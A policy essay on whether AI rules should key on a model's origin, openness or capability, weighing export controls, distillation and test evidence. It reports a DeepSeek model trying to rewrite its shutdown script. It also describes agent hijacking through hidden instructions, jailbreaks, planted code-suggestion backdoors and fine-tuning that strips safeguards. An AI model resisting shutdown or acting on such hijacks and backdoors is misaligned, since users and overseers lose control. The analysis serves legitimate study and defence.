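# Should AI controls depend on a model's country of origin, its open weights or its capability?

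## The three attributes and the rules that use them

Governments that want to limit the risks of AI have to decide which models their rules will cover. Most rules sort models by one or more of three attributes: the country a model comes from, whether anyone can download it, and how capable it is. In July 2026 the choice between these attributes became a public dispute in Washington. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and was about to publish it for anyone to download. Officials weighed trade restrictions on the company and liability for US firms that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models, as the law professor Chinmayi Sharma recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026).

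Others wanted controls to depend on capability alone. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed safety tests for the most capable models, whatever their origin and whether open or closed. Dario Amodei, who runs the US developer Anthropic, backed mandatory testing on the same terms. The disagreement was partly about which harms to prevent. People worried about hackers will want different rules from people worried about the Chinese army, even if both call their concern national security.

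### Weights and who can hold them

A model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on data. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and uses the weights to do calculations on them. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model and alter it.

Developers decide how much access to a model they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access. At the most restricted level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At less restricted levels, they can use it through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney, or send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), as with Anthropic's Claude. Some developers also let customers adapt a model through the API. All of these are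 closed models, because the weights stay with the developer or with hosts that it chooses. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. An open-source release also includes the training data and code, under a licence that lets users do what they like with them. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without the training code. This difference matters little for most of the risks at issue, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

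The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. The result is a derivative model, and a popular set of weights can have thousands of them. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and once copies of the weights are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them. In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's outputs, so a company can distil a closed model without having its weights.

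### A Chinese model is not the same as a Chinese service

When someone types into DeepSeek's own chatbot, the text goes to DeepSeek, which stores data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. In 2025, security researchers found code in the chatbot's login page that could send some login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the US (Fortune, 2025).

A US company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines has no such connection to the developer. The software company Anara tells its customers in *Models built in China, hosted in the US* that it runs Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on American servers, and that nothing they type reaches China or the companies that made the models.

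The US government's testers work the same way. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's weights and ran them on CAISI's servers instead of using Z.ai's API. They warned that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Their findings are therefore about the weights, and a buyer of Z.ai's hosted service should not assume that they also apply to that service.

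Local hosting does not remove what training put into a model's weights. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it listed censored answers and security shortcomings among its concerns. Those problems remain when a firm hosts such a model in Virginia. A firm that hosts a model itself can also still have commercial ties to the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, as Sharma notes.

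### Four harms

**Misuse by third parties.** Someone with no link to the developer uses a model to harm strangers, for example by breaking into computers or getting help with a biological weapon. Open weights make this easier because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor what they do. Some models have few safeguards to remove. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still add up to a large increase in risk.

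**Hidden behaviour or data exposure.** Here the user is the victim. The service may pass on confidential text, or the model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Data exposure depends mostly on who runs the model, while hidden behaviour depends mostly on who trained it. Running a Chinese model on an American server therefore largely avoids data exposure but does not reduce the risk of hidden behaviour.

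**Economic dependence.** A country or an industry can build so much on one supplier's models that leaving becomes very expensive. Sharma compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Sharma grants that the comparison is imperfect. The owner of a weight file can copy it and keep it forever, and moving a Chinese model to US chips takes days. The country or industry would depend instead on the next release, and on the tools and trained engineers available for one family of models. Sharma calls this dependence shallow for now.

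**Strategic gain by a rival state.** An authoritarian government could build better models than its rivals and use them for military superiority or repression at home. This is Amodei's chief worry, and in his statement for Anthropic he says it doesn't matter whether such models have open weights or whether US businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. If he is right, rules about what Americans may download would do almost nothing to reduce this risk, and the useful controls are those on chips and large-scale distillation.

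### Three families of instrument

Export controls govern what leaves a country and who receives it. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, such a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

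Export controls apply to outward transfers, such as a shipment of chips or a copy of closed weights sent to a foreign data centre. Since November 2026, new rules have also restricted remote use of advanced US chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Export controls are poorly suited to incoming models. The Entity List, for example, names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, so listing Moonshot would directly restrict what Americans send it. A source close to the administration told Axios, for *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, that listing Chinese labs would in effect cut off US access to their technology as well. That may be so, but it would be a side effect of a control on exports. Weights that are already public are also hard to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox*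 describes how the export rule of January 2025 covered only certain closed weights and left out published ones.

Export controls depend on the recipient, so they add a fourth attribute, the user's nationality, which is easy to confuse with the model's country of origin. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The models were American, and the licence requirement depended on the user's nationality. Airbnb, by contrast, is an American company whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, so a rule about foreign users would not affect its choice of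 model. Nor would a rule about Chinese models stop a Chinese citizen from using Claude.

Procurement exclusions bar a government, and often its contractors, from buying or using certain products, but they generally don't restrict anyone else. A December 2025 law required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, but no such law applies to a hotel chain or a university with no government contract. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and suggests this is because a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

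Release thresholds impose duties on a model's release once its capability, or the computing power used to train it, passes a set level. Under Hassabis's plan, a new standards body would decide which benchmark scores make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, these models would have to pass the tests to be deployed in the US market, while weaker models from startups and universities would stay exempt.

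This kind of threshold works best on a company that wants American customers. It is less effective against a lab that posts its weights online from abroad and sells nothing in the United States, though a regulator could still act against American firms that host the weights. It has no effect on a model that nobody releases. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

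Some ideas fit none of these families. In November 2026, officials were considering whether to require US companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would not restrict any transaction, but would rely on embarrassment to discourage companies from using the models.

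### Proxies and their two errors

Each of these instruments relies on a proxy, an attribute that an official can check and that the rule treats as a sign of risk. Examples are the developer's address, a download link and a test score. The rules use proxies because an official cannot tell by looking at a file whether someone will attack a hospital with it.

A proxy can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. If a government restricts all open-weight models to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, the rule covers a small translation model that could not attack anything but misses a closed model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards. Amodei's statement for Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so a general ban would destroy something valuable. A ban on their use by US businesses would also miss the people most likely to misuse them, because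 "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". An exemption can fail too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models a terrible idea, but argues that this does not mean such models should escape requirements to reduce risk.

The two errors trade off against each other. If a regulator lowers a capability threshold, the rule misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Regulators have much less room to adjust rules based on origin or openness, since a model's weights are either public or not. Combining attributes also shifts the balance, because a rule for models that are both Chinese and open-weight covers fewer harmless models than a rule for either group alone, but misses more of the dangerous ones.

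The errors are also not equally serious. A government that wrongly restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction later, though businesses and researchers will have gone without the model in the meantime. It cannot recall a dangerous model whose weights have been released. This is a reason for caution about open releases, but only where the harm is misuse. Whether restricting a model is an error also depends on the harm. If the Pentagon bars DeepSeek's weights from a computer with no outside connection, the ban does nothing to prevent data exposure, but it may still be a sensible precaution against a backdoor.

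### Eight combinations

Each attribute has two values, so there are eight kinds of model. In the table, "domestic" means American, and "more capable" means scoring near the top on general tests in the second half of 2026.

| Origin | Access | Capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Closed | More | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Domestic | Closed | Less | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
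| Domestic | Open | More | Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling |
| Domestic | Open | Less | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b |
| Foreign | Closed | More | Moonshot's Kimi K3, 16 to 27 July 2026 |
| Foreign | Closed | Less | Baidu's models before it began releasing weights |
| Foreign | Open | More | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Foreign | Open | Less | Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B |

Some of these placements are better supported than others. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when it came out, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Inkling is in its row mostly because of its size, which Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* gives as 975 billion parameters, and size is weak evidence of ability. That row has few models in any case. In July, Axios described powerful American alternatives to the Chinese open models as "limited at best".

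Models also move between rows. Kimi K3 was available only through hosted services for eleven days before Moonshot published its weights, and a rule about open weights would not have applied to it during that time. GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models in the world when OpenAI released it, but within months it was not, so a fixed capability threshold will cover more and more ordinary models. The capability column also depends on the test. Kimi K3 came close to the American leaders on general benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below them at hacking.

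The July proposals covered different parts of this table. Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would apply to the two foreign open rows, regardless of the models' capability. The tests Hassabis wants would cover the four "more capable" rows. An export control on weights can be reliably enforced only for the two domestic closed rows.

In practice the attributes overlap. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million scientific articles for the language models researchers had used. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use. For those researchers, a restriction on open weights would mostly affect Chinese models, even if it didn't mention China.

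## What a model's country of origin reveals about risk

A rule about Chinese models must define which models are Chinese. DeepSeek's own chatbot is an easy case, since a Chinese company trained the model and runs the servers. But many American products contain Chinese weights that someone other than the original developer has altered, and whether those altered models count as Chinese depends on the rule's definition.

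The American company Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere built Cursor's main coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised the case in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Large defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon, and Cotton wanted a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He counts Cursor's agent among them because of the weights Anysphere started from. A rule based on the location of the company's headquarters or on its owner would treat the same agent as American.

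### Five definitions of origin

The table applies five definitions to Composer 2 and two other models. Airbnb's customer-service assistant runs on a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, according to US security agencies.

| Definition | Cursor's Composer 2 | Airbnb's customised Qwen | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | United States | United States | China |
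| Developer's owners | SpaceX | Airbnb's shareholders | Moonshot's investors |
| Government that can compel the developer | United States, but China for the base model | United States, but China for the base model | China |
| Place of hosting | Wherever Cursor or its host runs it | United States | Anywhere, since the weights are public |
| Source of the base weights | China | China | China |

Ownership is a weak guide to a model's country of origin. CAISI notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors outside China can own part of it, but Chinese officials can still summon its managers. Headquarters are a better guide, though a company could register in Singapore and keep its engineers in Beijing. Both matter mainly as clues to which government can compel the developer, and defining origin that way comes closest to what people fear. A derivative model has at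 least two developers, so a regulator has to ask which government can compel each of them. Chinese officials could have put pressure on Moonshot before it published Kimi K2.5, but they have no such hold over Anysphere.

Airbnb told House investigators that it runs its Qwen models on US servers and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models are therefore American by place of hosting, which determines where guests' messages go, but Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained the base model.

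Base weights remain part of a model's history however often companies alter or move it. But the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned in November 2026 that companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A firm that buys one of those products could be running Chinese weights without knowing it.

### When one country's model learns from another's

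Distillation makes lineage even harder to define. The main public evidence comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, published in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

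The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This doesn't undermine the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the model-by-model lists.

Training on Claude's answers doesn't make Kimi K3 an American model, because Moonshot decided what to ask Claude, which answers to keep and what else to train on. But a definition of origin must still account for distillation, because a model can pick up another model's behaviour by training on its outputs. DeepSeek made a smaller version of its R1 model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the small model's base weights are American. When the security company CrowdStrike tested the small model, it wrote less secure code if the prompt contained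 politically sensitive words, as the full R1 did, and the effect was often stronger.

That model would have passed a rule that traced only base weights, but not one based on the developer, since DeepSeek released it. However, an American firm could do the same distillation, and its model would be American on every line of the table while still having behaviors learned from R1.

Just Security, an online journal of law and security, cites research suggesting that a model distilled from another without the original developer's consent can have much of the original's ability but weaker limits on its use. A model distilled from Claude may therefore comply with requests that Claude would refuse.

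### The argument for counting origin

The argument for basing controls on a model's country of origin has three premises: a government can compel a developer to serve its interests, the developer can shape what its model does or receive what people type into it, and users cannot detect either. If all three are true, a buyer has reason to consider the developer's country before anything has gone wrong.

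The argument also holds only if the government has some reason to act against the particular user, which Cotton takes for granted in his letter. That is easy to believe when the user is a contractor writing software for the Pentagon, but much harder when it is a chain of garden centres, unless the harm would affect every user alike.

Each premise also has to be checked separately for a service run from China and for a Chinese model's weights on an American server, because the two give the developer very different opportunities.

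### Can the government compel the developer?

The legal part of this premise is strong. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the country's interim rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities.

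The existence of these powers doesn't show that officials have used them to turn a model against foreign users. The September advisory says only that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is weaker than direction, and that even this wording is hedged. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI. In any case, the advisory is about how Chinese companies trained their models. A company would copy an American model for its own commercial reasons, so the copying reveals little about whether it would sabotage its customers if officials asked.

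Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that a power matters even while nobody uses it. But countries other than China have such powers too. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A buyer in Berlin or Delhi could cite that order in making the same argument against American services.

If Beijing orders DeepSeek to change its chatbot, the change can take effect the same day. To affect a model with open weights, an order has to come before the developer publishes them. An order to Alibaba in December can't alter a file that Airbnb downloaded in June, although it could affect the next version Airbnb downloads.

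### What the developer can do

The premise is true when the developer runs the model as a service, because the developer receives every prompt and can change the model at any time, even for a single customer.

Local hosting removes most of the data exposure, as even the House committees accept, according to IANS. Data could still leak in two ways. A model trained to send data out could do so if it works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as email or a command line, and the surrounding software allows it. Code that comes with the weights could also leak data. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, a widely used software library for running models, that let a malicious configuration file execute code on the user's machine. An operator can deal with both risks by restricting the machine's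 network access and reading the code, which is wise for a model from any country.

There is good evidence that the developer can still shape behaviour through training. CrowdStrike tested the full R1 on its own, without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They paired each task with 121 combinations of these details and sent each resulting prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. Another language model scored the code for security. On 85 answers that a human had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

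R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, which makes it sound larger than it is. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 without a trigger. CrowdStrike also picked this example from 121 combinations, and the most extreme of many noisy results usually exaggerates the real effect. The pattern across several related triggers is stronger evidence than any single result.

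R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to produce it. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the refusal must have come from training. The two Western models in CrowdStrike's published comparison are also open-weight, so openness cannot explain the difference.

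CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its programming as a side effect. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent misalignment".

An earlier report of the same research, the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), supports this reading. It says that prompts mentioning the Islamic State also led to flawed code. A saboteur working for Beijing would have little reason to single out a group that nearly every government opposes, but a model that had learned to treat some groups as bad might well include it. The motive makes no difference to someone whose website leaks passwords, but it matters for policy because an accidental side effect will show up in guessable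 places, while a competent saboteur would choose triggers that are harder to guess.

Citing the consultancy Booz Allen, Cotton writes in his letter that Chinese models produce worse and more vulnerable code "when the user is American". CrowdStrike's study doesn't support that claim. Its prompts included users "based in the USA", but the triggers CrowdStrike singles out are Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

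Political censorship is the clearest case of a government's influence on a model's weights, but its extent varies by language. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking questions on topics where the Chinese Communist Party has a known line. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. An American company would therefore see little of this censorship when using the model in English, but much more if it served Chinese-speaking customers.

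### Can users detect it?

Someone who uses a service sees only the answers. The provider could behave well while a customer is testing and change the model afterwards.

Weights are easier to examine because they stay the same. Anyone can download the same file and repeat CrowdStrike's experiment, and any flaw that one laboratory finds is present in every unaltered copy. But anyone looking for political bias in a Chinese model would try mentioning Tibet, and CrowdStrike found the flaw because its triggers were easy to guess, as the company itself says.

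A planted trigger could be any phrase. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with the training data of a code-suggestion model so that, in certain contexts, it suggests an insecure function instead of a safe one. The suggestion would look ordinary to a programmer. The attacker need not be the developer, because models learn from enormous amounts of public code written by strangers. A Chinese or Russian hacker could therefore put a backdoor in an American model, and knowing the model's country of origin would not help anyone detect it.

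Researchers are working on ways to find such triggers, and one approach is to ask the model. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), researchers told models with planted backdoors that a hidden phrase might make them write vulnerable code, and asked them to identify the phrase. A tester can then add the proposed phrase to unrelated programming requests and see whether the code gets worse. If it does, the tester has found a backdoor, but if it doesn't, the model may have no backdoor or may have given the wrong phrase.

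Every method of this kind is lopsided in the same way, so Cotton is right that auditing gives only limited assurance. But he draws a conclusion about Chinese models from a problem that affects every model. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of Claude or GPT. The reason to worry more about Kimi has to come from the other premises, about who could have given Moonshot an order and whether they would want to harm a given user. The argument is therefore strong for a weapons contractor, where even a small chance of a backdoor is unacceptable, and fairly weak for a company that summarises customer complaints.

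### Weak safeguards are a separate problem

Much of the evidence that people cite against Chinese models does not concern manipulation. The best-known numbers come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, it sent openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

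CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

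These weaknesses are serious, but they are failures to resist outsiders. A developer in any country with a small safety team or a rushed schedule would produce the same result. The numbers are not evidence that DeepSeek wanted its agents to be easy to hijack, and criminals anywhere could benefit.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to origin. Three of the four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4) are closed and the fourth, gpt-oss, has open weights, whereas all three DeepSeek models are open. NIST's announcement gives a single figure for the American group, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests. If gpt-oss was among them, then at least one open American model did far better than DeepSeek's, and openness cannot fully explain the gap. The comparison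 would still be between companies, and one open American model is weak evidence about countries.

The models also differ in age, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of country of origin. DeepSeek released the first R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Developers everywhere were learning about these attacks during the seven months in between.

CAISI's later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how test methods can widen the measured gap between American and Chinese models. In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American closed models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra filters on, but ran the Chinese weights without added filters. This is a sensible way to advise a company choosing between a service and weights it would host itself, because it compares the products on offer. But it is an unfair comparison of American and Chinese training,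 because the filters affect the results. A cleaner test would compare open-weight models of similar age and ability from both countries, all without added filters.

The same assessment contains the best evidence against treating Chinese models as a single group. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model and used the most effective for each scenario. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

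Two Chinese companies, little more than a year apart, produced models with very different resistance to hijacking. A buyer who knew only that both companies were Chinese would have learned almost nothing about this risk. The DeepSeek results covered three models from one company, so they cannot support the claim Lutnick made when announcing them, that they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

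Agents built on American models can be hijacked too. CAISI, its British counterpart and the security company Gray Swan analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a well-defended model also tended to work on less well-defended ones, but the reverse was not true.

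Insecure code is similarly widespread. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) examined the new weaknesses that five models introduced while reworking insecure programs. For GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a small DeepSeek model, the most common was failing to check what users typed in. Only the DeepSeek model introduced code that trusted unchecked input in a security decision, but one type of flaw in one small model could easily be a quirk of that model.

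### Which harms follow origin

A model's country of origin is a good guide to data exposure when the developer runs the service, because the developer receives users' text and its government can compel it to hand that text over. The exposure depends on who hosts the model, wherever the weights came from. If a company in Shanghai hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss, its customers' text would be just as exposed to Chinese law as if they had used DeepSeek's own service.

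Origin is a moderate guide to hidden behaviour. The relevant definition of origin here is lineage, meaning who trained the base weights and whose outputs were used in later training. Political censorship follows lineage quite closely. Accidental flaws like those in R1 seem to follow it too, at least in one family of models. Deliberate backdoors might, but the evidence for that is about opportunity and motive. On those grounds alone, a careful buyer could reasonably keep Chinese weights out of weapons software while accepting them for low-stakes uses such as restaurant bookings.

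The risk of misuse by third parties hardly depends on a model's origin. A working exploit does the same damage whether the model that wrote it came from Hangzhou or San Francisco, and a hacker will use any model that can write one and doesn't refuse. Weak safeguards make misuse easier, but safeguards vary so much between companies in the same country that testing a model is a far better guide to this risk than its country of origin.

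Users do depend economically on a model's country of origin, because they need the developer's next release. According to Faisal, Anysphere told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, which suggests that at least one heavy user takes this dependence seriously.

When the risk is strategic gain by a rival state, country of origin is the right guide to whose models to worry about, but a ban on downloads would come too late to prevent that gain. If the September advisory is right, Moonshot got what it wanted from Claude while training Kimi K3, before any American company could use the new model.

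## What open weights reveal about risk

Whether a model's weights are public matters most for misuse by third parties, which the model's country of origin barely predicts. Openness is also easier to check than origin, since a regulator only has to try the download link. A working link shows that the developer has given up control of the model, but it is no evidence that the model can do anything dangerous.

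### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its model as a service can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards quickly or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with the copies other people run. Supporters of openness accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, says that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

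The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version later, but someone using the model to write malware will keep the old one. This differs from patching ordinary software, where most users want the fix.

Some safeguards, such as filters that check prompts and answers, run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights go without them unless they add their own. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which the safety organisation Concordia AI gave a DeepSeek model the chance to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model tried to rewrite it 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

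Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model's weights, whether those weights are open or closed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of Meta's open Llama 2 and of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI can reject a customer's training data or shut the service down, but Meta has no such option with Llama 2. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened safeguards and standard tests often missed the change, so a hospital that trains a model on its medical notes might never find out that it had done this.

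Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that some safeguards are trivial to disable but still help to prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people.

### Models with little dangerous capability

Losing control of a model matters little if the model can't do much harm. According to Özcan and colleagues, some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A rule for all open-weight models would treat these models alike.

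Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore needs to know what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards and tried to make it more dangerous. OpenAI tested this for its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

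This test is more useful than counting refusals because it measures how dangerous the model could be if the refusals fail. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers could only make the model as dangerous as they knew how to in 2025. As training methods and the software around models improve, the same weights could become more dangerous than the test found, when the developer can no longer act on the result.

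Developers can also leave dangerous skills out of a model. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent trained its Hy4 model only on "defensive" cybersecurity material. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), Tencent left out material on making hacking tools and breaking into systems but trained Hy4 to find and fix software flaws. The company's testers found no sign of increased hacking risk.

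An attacker can't recover a missing skill by removing a refusal, and would instead have to teach the model that skill, which takes data and expertise. But finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, so Tencent's distinction between defence and attack may not hold. The company has promised to publish a safety report with the weights, which would let outsiders check whether it does.

Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive modification. One method, used in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is to attack the model during its training so that it learns to resist. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have so far found that the best withstand only several hundred. The field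 had no systematic way to compare these claims, so *TamperBench* introduced a common test with nine kinds of attack on 21 open models. Until a defence holds up in tests like this, regulators should assume that a published model's refusals will not stop a determined user.

### The marginal-risk argument

Even a model with dangerous abilities may add little danger if attackers already have something as good. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued for measuring an open model's risk against its substitutes, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reasoned similarly in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

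This argument for releasing a model's weights depends on three premises. Attackers must be able to get a comparable model elsewhere, that model must cost about the same and be as convenient to use, and the release must not make later, more dangerous releases easier to justify. If all three are true, withholding the weights prevents little harm and loses the benefits of publishing them.

The first premise is more often true than it was in 2024, since the best open models are now only months behind the closed ones. But a substitute has to be good at the particular task. Commey points out that a model might replace another for finding software flaws but be unable to carry out a whole intrusion. The premise is also false for any model clearly ahead of everything people can download. An attacker might get the same ability from a closed service with prompts that get past its refusals, but the provider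 can notice and close the account.

The second premise is weakest on price, because a release can add risk by making an existing ability much cheaper. Commey reports that in July 2026 AISI estimated the cost of running several models through a long simulated cyberattack: about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The estimates use advertised prices and leave out labour and an attack's other costs, and an attempt with a cheaper model may be less likely to succeed.

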